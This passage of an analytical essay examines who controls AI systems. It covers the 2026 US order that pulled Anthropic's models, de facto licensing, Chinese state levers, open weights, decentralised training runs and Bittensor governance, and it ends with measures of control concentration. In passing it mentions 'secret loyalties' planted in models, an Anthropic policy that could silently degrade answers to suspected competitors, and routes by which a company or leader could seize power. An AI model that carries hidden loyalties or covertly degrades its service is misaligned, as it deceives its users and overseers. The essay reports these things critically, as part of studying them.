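On 30 June Lutnick announced that he had withdrawn the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future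 models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

The government stopped the models for less than three weeks. The new rules are probably the more important result, because they have no end date and cover models that don't exist yet. In effect, the government used its power to stop an AI model as leverage to gain some power over the rules.

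The order also made access to the models more exclusive for a time. The public had no access for two weeks, but the order did not prevent Anthropic's American employees from using them. Then the government decided which organisations could have Mythos. Taking a dangerous capability off the market may be justified, but it leaves fewer people with access to it, which Davidson and colleagues consider a risk factor for AI-enabled coups.

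### De facto licensing

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) considers the request to OpenAI to have settled whether the government was treating Anthropic as a special case.

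Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has argued the point at most length. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner had set out the reasoning in August in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*:

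1. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.
2. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market.
3. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6, knowing what had happened to Anthropic.
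4. The government cleared the full release of GPT-5.6, and in August it reportedly finalised the framework but kept it secret.
5. No single step created a licensing regime, but together they did.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, came close to confirming this at a House hearing in July. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next AI company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

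The secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. Conner imagines the government giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence of anything like this, but outsiders don't know which models the framework covers and would have trouble proving favouritism under rules they can't read.

"Licensing" is not quite accurate legally. A licensed industry usually has published conditions and a way to appeal, and selling without a licence is an offence. An American developer may still release a model without asking, at its own risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release. But the practical difference is small for a company whose main product could disappear a few days after launch. Conner's description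 seems fair for large American developers that run models on their own servers. It doesn't extend to openly released models, which the framework leaves out, or to Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Doubts about the government's authority

The legal case for the June order was weak in several places. The main doubt is whether giving someone access to a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it.

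Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the deemed-export rule excludes ordinary compiled programs, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. The regulation on military intelligence also fit poorly, because it concerns a few named countries and the letter covered Canadians and Danes.

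Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, brought the first challenge. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the filing, so the court had little left to vacate.

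Anthropic objected in public but obeyed the order and negotiated. A company might do that even if it were certain to win in court. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the model costs it $50 million a day.

| Response | Days without the model | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the government's terms | 19 | $950 million |
| Sue and wait for a final judgment | 180 | $9 billion |
| Sue and persuade a judge to suspend the order | 10 | $500 million |

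If the company must wait for a final judgment, it should accept any terms that cost it less than about $8 billion, but it has no financial reason to accept any terms if a judge will suspend the order within ten days. The government's power therefore depends heavily on how quickly a court will suspend a doubtful order, and judges tend to be cautious about this when the government cites national security.

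Competition makes waiting even more harmful to a company. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading American companies have been within a few months of each other in capability and that their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. A company that went six months without its best model could lose its place among the leaders. The country would lose little if the government shut down one company's model, because its rivals' models are nearly as capable. Competition therefore makes each company easier for the state to discipline, even as it protects customers.

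### The dispute with the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had chosen to fight a different part of the government, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. They disagreed over which tasks the military could use Claude for. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted to use Claude without those restrictions.

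Anthropic's complaint, reposted by the local blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), alleges that the government retaliated. The president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later, the Secretary of War ordered officials to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic argued that the law behind the designation covers only work on Department of War contracts, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic sues U.S. government over ‘supply chain risk’ label on Claude*.

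This is the best evidence that American firms keep some power of their own. A state that could set an agent's task itself would not have needed to punish the company for refusing. Anthropic also had allies whom the government couldn't easily silence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, wrote to the court in support of Anthropic. Several civil liberties groups did the same in EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

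However, Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. As with the three models in Network A, one supplier's refusal has little effect if another will do the work. The courts were also slow to resolve the dispute. It was in two federal courts by April, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre. By mid-June, more than three months after the designation, the California case had only reached Anthropic's request for judgment without a trial.

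### How a state can divide power

A state, like a firm, consists of many people who may disagree. It counts as one controller only if some person or body in it can overrule the rest. Agencies, legislatures and courts can each prevent any person or body from having that power.

Requiring several agencies to approve a decision divides power among them. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House that an is-informed letter needs no formal approval from them and that the June letter had no interagency review. One department could therefore make the decision alone, although four normally have a say in licence applications. Congress could require the other three to approve any letter that affects more than a few customers.

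Legislatures write the statutes that agencies rely on and control the agencies' budgets. Kessler was speaking at a budget hearing, where his bureau wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Members of both parties criticised the bureau's methods, but by then Fable was already back. In August the Senate Commerce Committee was still planning to consider frontier AI bills, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. One proposal discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems. The major proposals to regulate frontier AI were still not law in early December, Transformer reported that month.

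Courts can influence a government before anyone sues. J. Benton Heath, writing in Just Security four days before the Anthropic letter, argued that a compulsory permit system without a statute would fail in court at once, even though the government might like to have one. Supreme Court rulings have similarly left the federal government few ways to regulate openly released models, according to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. But this influence is limited, because a government that can't defend a formal permit system may send private letters and make requests instead, and if a company complies, a court has nothing to review.

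All three checks depend on timing. A court that rules after six months can give a customer its product back and perhaps award damages. But it can't give a company back a six-month lead over its rivals, and it may not be able to undo a seizure of power, because the ruling would only work if the people who seized power obeyed it. The faster AI improves, the more decisions will take effect before a court or legislature responds to them.

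Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. An automatic expiry date would strengthen these safeguards considerably. If every such order lapsed after 14 days unless a judge renewed it, delay would work against the government. A judge might let a dangerous model back onto the market, so the government would need better evidence than Anthropic says it received in June.

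### China's legal and ownership levers

China's government has more ways to direct its AI companies, some of which are written into its laws. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Anthropic had this kind of law in mind when it barred Chinese-owned customers in 2025.

China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" in their output. A service that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes the result as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce. The US government has not gone nearly as far. Trump's 2025 order against "woke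 AI" covers models that federal agencies buy, although Conner fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a commercial model as a condition of its release.

The Chinese state can also act from inside a company. In April 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao. Reuters reported in August 2021 that the stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A stake that small would not normally come with a board seat. One director can't outvote the other two, but hears about the company's plans early. China's Company Law also requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate within them.

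Chinese regulators can act as fast as Lutnick did. In November 2020 they halted a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech.

The greatest difference from the American cases is that a Chinese company has less recourse afterwards. Anthropic denounced the June order within hours and was already suing the government over the Pentagon's designation. A Chinese company has much less hope of help from a judge. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of China's supreme court, told judges to reject judicial independence as a false Western ideal. Chinese provinces and ministries do compete with each other, and a company may find a useful patron among them. But the central leadership can overrule any of them, so they are more like branches of one government than independent powers.

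Neither government can simply give orders to the other's companies, and this is the clearest way in which control over AI is divided today. Other countries benefit less from this division. If half the owners in Network B moved to Germany but kept their American model makers, the US government could still cut off their access to the models, and the German government would gain only the power to add its own restrictions. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the US power to shut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

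### Estimates of extreme concentration

*Paths to extreme power concentration* puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent (nonplus, 2026). The essay, by an author using the name nonplus, appeared in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought on 26 November 2026.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gave even odds that both assumptions hold would put the chance of this outcome, by these routes, at about 12 per cent.

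Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, or roughly a third of the total. The author puts this figure lower mainly because officials in the company's own government can notice its growing power and block it.

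These ranges are judgements, and the author says they are wide and mix gut estimates with a simple model, which itself takes more detailed gut estimates as inputs. Such a model can show whether a person's guesses are consistent with each other, but not whether they are accurate, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check them against.

The June case supports part of the author's reasoning about companies. The government learned of a problem, apparently from another company, and soon had two leading models taken off the market. But Anthropic had announced both models and given some outsiders access to them. A company leader who wanted to seize power would more likely use a model that outsiders had never seen, and an order restricting foreign access would do little to stop that. Cotra also worries that every country's military may eventually depend on AI for protection against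 other countries' AI, and that a government might then rely on the company it needed to restrain.

The powers that let a president stop an ambitious company could also help the president recruit it, because a company that needs approval for each new model has a strong reason to be helpful. These powers could therefore make it easier for a head of government to join forces with a company, which is one of the two routes with the largest estimates. If courts and Congress could check the president's use of these powers, the government could restrain companies with less risk of this.

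### Merging Western projects

Some proposals would merge all Western work on AGI into a single project, perhaps under the US government. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, revised March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded that such a merger would concentrate power, and gave three reasons.

A single merged AI project would have more resources than any one company, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice that something was wrong, such as a secret loyalty in a model. The project would also have no competitor to outdo on safety and less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Finally, it would be closer to the government, partly because a president has limited attention and could follow one project much more closely than five.

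Hadshar and Davidson consider several safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or barring the project by law from political lobbying. They doubt that such safeguards would last. As a monopoly, the project would not lose customers to competitors if it stopped sharing its products, so sharing would depend on a policy that its leaders or the government could reverse.

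The main arguments for a merger concern safety and security. A single project would end the race between Western companies, which may tempt them to neglect safety, and might better protect its models from theft. But a merger might also push China to speed up and to try harder to steal the models. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect very unclear. They tentatively think a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

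They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If building AGI cost $100 billion and the market were worth $250 billion, two projects could split the revenue and each make a profit of $25 billion. Governments can also get involved in AI through contracts and partnerships, without merging projects.

The events of 2026 weaken one part of this analysis and support another. Hadshar and Davidson expected separate companies to be more independent of the government than a single project would be. The requests and letters of June show that a government can get substantial obedience from separate companies too, so the difference is probably smaller than it looked in 2024. But the OpenAI and Google scientists who backed Anthropic in court understood the technology and worked for other companies. After a merger, they would have had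 the same employer as Anthropic's staff, and that employer might have been the government they were criticising.

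## Open weights and training shared among many owners

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June because its customers had access to the model but no copy of it. A developer that releases a model with open weights gives up that ability, because it publishes the model's parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run the model and modify it. The developer can later delete the files from its own site, but other people's copies will keep working.

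Open weights are the best evidence that architecture can by itself change who has control. In Network B, the most popular model maker can cut off 6,000 agents. In Network C, each owner keeps its own copy of a model, so no maker can cut off any agents. It is less obvious how much other power an owner gains by having the model files.

### What the weights give an owner

Once the weights are open, the maker can no longer stop the agents or secretly make the model worse. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Anthropic could not have applied such a policy to a copy on somebody else's server.

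A maker that releases a model's weights shares the power to shape the model. An owner with the weights can fine-tune the model for its own work, and can also train away the maker's refusals. This gives the owner more power but puts everyone else at greater risk, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. The owner still starts from what the maker built, however, and may know little about how it was made. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out that each component of an AI system has its own degree of openness. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, for example, came with weights but without the code and data that produced them, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

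The missing data can reveal a secret loyalty that questioning the model might miss, as in the experiment Lamerton describes, but an owner who has only the weights can't check that data. If all 120 owners in Network C downloaded the same model, a loyalty planted by its maker could reach all 12,000 agents, twice as many as the largest maker reaches in Network B.

Some open-weight licences allow almost any use, while Meta's Llama licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A developer can enforce a licence only by going to court, which is much slower than refusing service and may be hopeless against an owner in another country.

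The maker also decides whether to publish its next model. An owner's copy won't get worse, but it may fall behind newer models, and an owner whose competitors rent better ones may have to start renting too.

Hardware limits who can use the weights. At one byte per parameter, a model with 8.6 billion parameters needs 8.6 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with 72 billion needs 72 gigabytes, and one with 535 billion needs 535 gigabytes, which requires a server full of specialised chips. Very few companies supply those chips, and *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls the hardware layer extremely concentrated.

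### Owned and rented machines

An owner can run its copy on its own machines or on a rented cloud. This table compares both options with renting the whole model from its maker.

| Power | Model rented from its maker | Own copy, rented cloud | Own copy, own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Shaping the model | Maker, at any time | Maker before release, owner afterwards | Maker before release, owner afterwards |
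| Stopping the agent | Owner, maker, cloud provider, state | Owner, cloud provider, state | Owner, state |
| Changing the rules | Owner, maker, cloud provider, state | Owner, cloud provider, state, and the maker through its licence | Owner, state, and the maker through its licence |

The owner in the middle column can still be cut off from its cloud provider, but it can recover faster than an owner who rents the model. It can copy its files to another provider and keep using the same model, so it doesn't have to adapt its agents. Its main problem would be finding spare machines during a shortage.

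In all three cases, a state can order an owner to stop, but open weights make the order harder to enforce. The US government stopped Fable 5 with a single letter. To stop a model that 120 owners run on their own machines, a government would have to find each of them, and some would be outside its territory.

Running a model on its own machines can be expensive for a small business. Suppose a suitable server costs $300,000 to buy and $60,000 a year to run, while a similar one rents for $24 an hour. Over three years, buying and running the server costs $480,000 and renting around the clock costs about $631,000, so buying is cheaper for a business that needs the server all the time. A business that needs it only a third of the time would pay about $210,000 in rent, so buying would cost $270,000 more. Many small businesses would reasonably decide that independence from a cloud provider isn't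 worth that much.

### How separate owners train one model

An owner who downloads weights has no control over the original training, which shapes a model more than anything else. Several groups have tried to share training too, by training one model over the internet on computers that belong to different people.

Training normally happens in a single data centre because the chips have to communicate constantly. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that, several times a second, the chips process a batch of data, adjust the weights slightly and share the adjustment with one another. An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion parameters and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. Sharing each adjustment would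 take about eight days, and training needs roughly 235,000 adjustments, so the training would take about 5,000 years.

The main solution is to let each computer work alone for longer and then send a much smaller message. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used this method to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Each round had six steps:

1. Every participant, or "peer", began with an identical copy of the model and its own portion of the training data.
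2. Each peer trained its copy alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes.
3. It calculated how far each parameter had moved, kept only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, and rounded them to two bits each. It saved what it had left out and added most of that to the next round's changes.
4. It uploaded the result to online storage run by the company Cloudflare.
5. A validator scored the uploads, partly by testing whether they made the model better at predicting text, and chose no more than 20.
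6. All the peers downloaded the chosen changes, averaged them and applied the average, which made their copies identical again.

The third step saves the most time. A full block of 4,096 changes at 32 bits each takes 131,072 bits. The 64 changes that remain each need two bits for the change itself and 12 for its position, or 896 bits in total, about 146 times fewer. Peers spent an average of 70 seconds per round exchanging results, so they were training about 94 per cent of the time.

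Because the run paid peers for their work, some might have tried to copy other peers' uploads. To detect this, the validator compared how much each upload improved the model on the peer's assigned data with how much it improved the model on other data. A peer whose upload helped more on the other data had probably not done its own training, and it got a negative score.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, with a different method. They cut the model into seven stages and gave each computer only one, which let owners of ordinary graphics cards take part. Coordinating programs passed each piece of text through the seven stages in order, then passed corrections back in reverse.

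Splitting a model could divide control in a way that copying can't. If seven independent parties each held the only copy of a different stage, any one of them could stop the model and none could run it alone. But home computers can disconnect at any moment, so Agora keeps several copies of each stage, and no contributor can stop the model by leaving. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds the full weights. In this run, though, nodes belonging to their company, Pluralis, regularly saved the stages to cloud storage for newcomers to download, so Pluralis could presumably have assembled the whole model.

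### The largest shared runs

The table lists four models that separate owners trained together. It also includes a larger model from Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University and now belongs to the organisation Open Athena. Marin trains in the usual way, on machines in one place. The computing figures for the shared runs use a standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

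| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computing, in units of 10²² operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 | Approved, up to 14 nodes at once |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 29 | Approved |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 48 | Open, at least 70 in total |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 | Open, 330 nodes in total |
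| Marin (2026) | 535 billion, of which 23 billion are active at a time | About 18 trillion | 270 (planned) | One project |

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest shared training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B narrowed that gap only slightly, since it used about 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience.

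Covenant-72B was much better than the earlier shared models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.1 per cent. Consilience, one of the earlier models, scored 24.2 per cent, no better than guessing among four options. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6 per cent. Training across many owners had therefore produced a respectable model, but one about three years behind the leaders.

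Epoch AI found that shared runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, shared training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, mainly because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble so much hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, around 40 times Covenant-72B's total but still short of the 2025 frontier. The slow progress from Consilience to Covenant-72B is another reason for caution, though two runs are little evidence of a trend.

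Shared training weakens one means of government control over AI, even if it remains well behind the frontier. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI rely on large data centres being easy to find. A government that monitors only those data centres would miss a model trained on scattered machines.

The same methods also help companies that share nothing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes their use both by communities training over the internet with no central control and by very large cloud companies training across their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches the second use, with a single run spread across a dozen sites that one company could own. The sites are thousands of kilometres apart, so that no one place has to supply 10 gigawatts of electricity.

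### Who makes the decisions in a shared run

People who contribute computers to a shared training run usually decide little beyond whether to take part. For Covenant-72B, the project's researchers chose the model's design and data. They also made sensible technical changes during the run, which the peers carried out. They extended the training schedule when fewer peers than expected took part, and later reduced the size of each round's update when progress slowed.

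Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could help train Covenant-72B without approval, but few individuals have that many. In each round, an average of about 24 peers submitted work, and the validator selected the work of about 17. Covenant AI probably spread control most by releasing the weights afterwards under the permissive Apache licence, which gave people who had contributed nothing the same rights over the finished model as the peers.

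Contributors could join the Pluralis-8B training run with much cheaper hardware, but the company controlled more of the decisions. A single program, the Authorizer, admitted each computer, checked that it was running the approved software and assigned it to a stage. Only Pluralis's own nodes averaged the contributors' results, because a contributor might disconnect halfway through. Yahya had described this pattern in cryptocurrency networks, where a list of approved members can give one gatekeeper power over many enforcers. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", but they hope later versions will need no central organiser.

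Marin has roughly the opposite arrangement, in which the machines are concentrated and the decisions are open. The project documents the whole run in public, including the architecture, the data and a prediction of the result (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). Outsiders can follow the training as it happens and object to a choice while it can still be changed. They could also reuse the entire recipe if they had enough computing power. Marin received its computing power as a gift from the foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Jen-Hsun Huang runs Nvidia, which made the chips. A project whose methods are about as open as possible can therefore still depend on one donor for its next model.

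### Bittensor's many wallets and three keys

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in a token called TAO for AI work. The network consists of "subnets", each devoted to one kind of task. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with room for up to 256 participants, or about 33,000 in total. Within a subnet, "miners" do the work and validators score it. Each group receives 41 per cent of the subnet's new tokens, and the subnet's owner gets 18 per cent.

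Each validator's scores are weighted by its stake, the tokens behind it, so whoever holds most of the stake can largely decide who gets paid. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could together have formed a majority of the stake. Miners' pay also followed their stake much more closely than their quality scores.

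Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another AI project. Bittensor changed its system for valuing subnets the day after their data ends. They found that stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets, so concentration may have fallen since then. But one person can own many wallets, which would make control more concentrated than the figures show.

Control over the network's rules is narrower still. In December 2024, Bittensor's *Governance* documentation page described a "Triumvirate" of three Opentensor Foundation employees who proposed changes and a Senate of the largest stakeholders' representatives who had to approve them by majority vote. According to the page's 2026 version, voting no longer takes place on the blockchain, and changes to the protocol go through three keys that belong to the Foundation. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, describes new reviewing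 bodies but states that the system isn't yet in use. Review by these bodies would add no check on the Triumvirate until they have members.

This arrangement led to a public dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI left Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the three-person structure "decentralization theatre" and accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of controlling it. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claims that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets, removed its power to moderate its own channels and sold tokens to pressure it. TAO lost 15 per cent of its value within two hours.

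Steeves denied most of this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he could not suspend payments and had no privileges beyond those of other token holders. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, which affected their payments as any sale would. He said these sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, but did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three keys.

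The public evidence doesn't establish whether Steeves controls the Triumvirate. Even if he doesn't, the holders of three keys at one foundation can change the rules for tens of thousands of participants, according to Bittensor's own documentation. On Buterin's axes, the network is far more decentralised in its architecture than in its politics.

When Covenant AI left Bittensor, it could keep its model and methods, and because the weights were open, Bittensor could not take back anyone's copy. But Covenant AI had to leave behind the blockchain that had coordinated and paid the peers, so it would need another way to recruit them for its next model.

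### The case that alternatives already exist

In October 2026, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a map of efforts to build AI outside the largest companies. They interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives and covered nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They concluded that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated. They found working alternatives everywhere else, and argued that these don't have to match the frontier to be useful.

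The Center exists to study and promote decentralisation, so it is not a neutral observer. It has published joint work with the blockchain company Flashbots, and one of its co-founders praised decentralisation in a press release from DCG, a company that invests in cryptocurrency. The map's three case studies come from the organisations that built the projects, including the Ethereum Foundation. Builders can explain how a system works, but they are a poor source on whether it is failing. The map is better evidence that alternatives exist than of how many people rely on them.

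These commitments make the finding about chips and frontier training more believable, because it goes against what the Center would like to be true. The finding is also a large exception, since every layer above depends on chips and the best open models usually come from somebody's expensive training run. The claim about not needing the frontier is reasonable for work like reading company filings, which a model behind the frontier can do well enough. It is weaker where AIs compete directly, as in cyber security, because an owner with a two-year-old model may lose to an attacker with a new one.

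David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a more basic criticism in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that "open" AI does not spread power by itself and can even strengthen large firms. When a company releases free software or a free model, outsiders test and improve it, and the company can build their improvements into its own products. Meta benefited in this way from PyTorch, its widely used software for building AI. People who use a free model still need computing power, which they often rent from the same few companies. A company can also cite its openness when it asks lawmakers for lighter rules.

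Suppose all 120 owners in Network B replaced their rented models with one open model but stayed on the same two clouds. The owners would gain because the three model makers could no longer cut them off. Together, the two cloud providers could still switch off every agent. They would probably also earn more, since the owners would now pay them directly for the computing that the model makers used to supply. If one of the providers had released the model, it would also have shaped all 12,000 agents.

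Critics of concentration therefore increasingly ask for more than openness. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) proposes judging AI projects by how open they are, how they are governed and whether they serve public values. Konwinski calls for a research commons where governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for computing, and scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories. Whoever allocated the commons' computing would still decide which researchers could train a model there.

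## How to count independent controllers

Network B has 120 owners, three model makers, two cloud providers and one state. This count gives a model maker with half the agents the same weight as one with a fifth, so it can make power look more evenly spread than it is. Three measures take size into account, each applied to one layer at a time. A layer is one level on which an agent depends, such as its owner or its cloud provider. Within a layer, a party's share, s, is the fraction of all agents it can reach.

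### Three measures

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. H is also the probability that two agents picked at random (possibly the same agent twice) have the same controller. It equals 1 if one party controls every agent and 1/n if n parties have equal shares. The economist Albert Hirschman presented a version in 1945, in a book about how states use foreign trade to gain power over each other. Competition authorities now use the index to judge mergers. They write shares as percentages, so their scale runs up to 10,000, and under US guidelines from 2023 a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

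The effective number of parties, 1/H, is the number of equal parties that would produce the same H. If two firms have 90 and 10 per cent of the agents, H is 0.82 and the effective number is about 1.2, which is close to a monopoly.

The third measure is the smallest group that could stop more than half the agents. With the shares in order from the largest down, it is the smallest k for which

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > ½

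Srinivasan and Lee proposed this measure for blockchains in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017) and called it the Nakamoto coefficient, after the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin.

Half is a meaningful threshold on a blockchain like Bitcoin because whoever controls more than half of the computing power can spend the same coins twice. A network of agents has no such threshold at half. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) warns that the coefficient suits only systems with such a threshold and doesn't reflect how the remaining shares are distributed. For agents, it makes sense to try several thresholds and report the effective number as well.

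### Network B, layer by layer

| Layer | Shares of the 12,000 agents | H | Effective number | Smallest stopping group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 120 equal shares | 0.0083 | 120 | 61 |
| Model makers | 50, 30 and 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Cloud providers | 60 and 40% | 0.52 | 1.9 | 1 |
| States | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the model makers, H is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and 1/0.38 is about 2.6. The stopping group is two because the largest maker has exactly half the agents, not more than half. Small differences in the size of the stopping group mean little. If a single agent switched to the largest maker's model, the group would shrink to one, while the effective number would hardly change. Srinivasan and Lee's threshold of 51 per cent would raise the figure for owners from 61 to 62.

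The owner, model maker, cloud provider and state can each stop an agent in Network B, so the power to stop the network is as concentrated as its most concentrated layer. Srinivasan and Lee apply the same reasoning to blockchains by calculating the coefficient for each essential part of the system and taking the minimum. For Network B, the minimum of 61, 2, 1 and 1 is 1, and adding a thousand owners would not change it.

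Only the owners assign tasks, so the effective number of controllers for that power is 120, unless a supplier influences the assignments by threatening a cut-off. Averaging the layers would hide the fact that in Network B the power to stop agents is very concentrated, while the power to direct them is widely spread.

The same calculation distinguishes the three example networks. In Network A, the owner row falls to 1 and 1, but the minimum for stopping is 1, as in Network B. The purchase of 119 firms did not change that minimum, although it left one party setting every task. Network C has no outside suppliers that can cut off its agents. If its owners were spread evenly over five states, stopping more than half the agents would require three states to act together.

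Changing the threshold also shows which parties can stop nearly everything in Network B.

| Share of agents to stop | Owners | Model makers | Cloud providers | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a third | 41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More than half | 61 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| More than nine-tenths | 109 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

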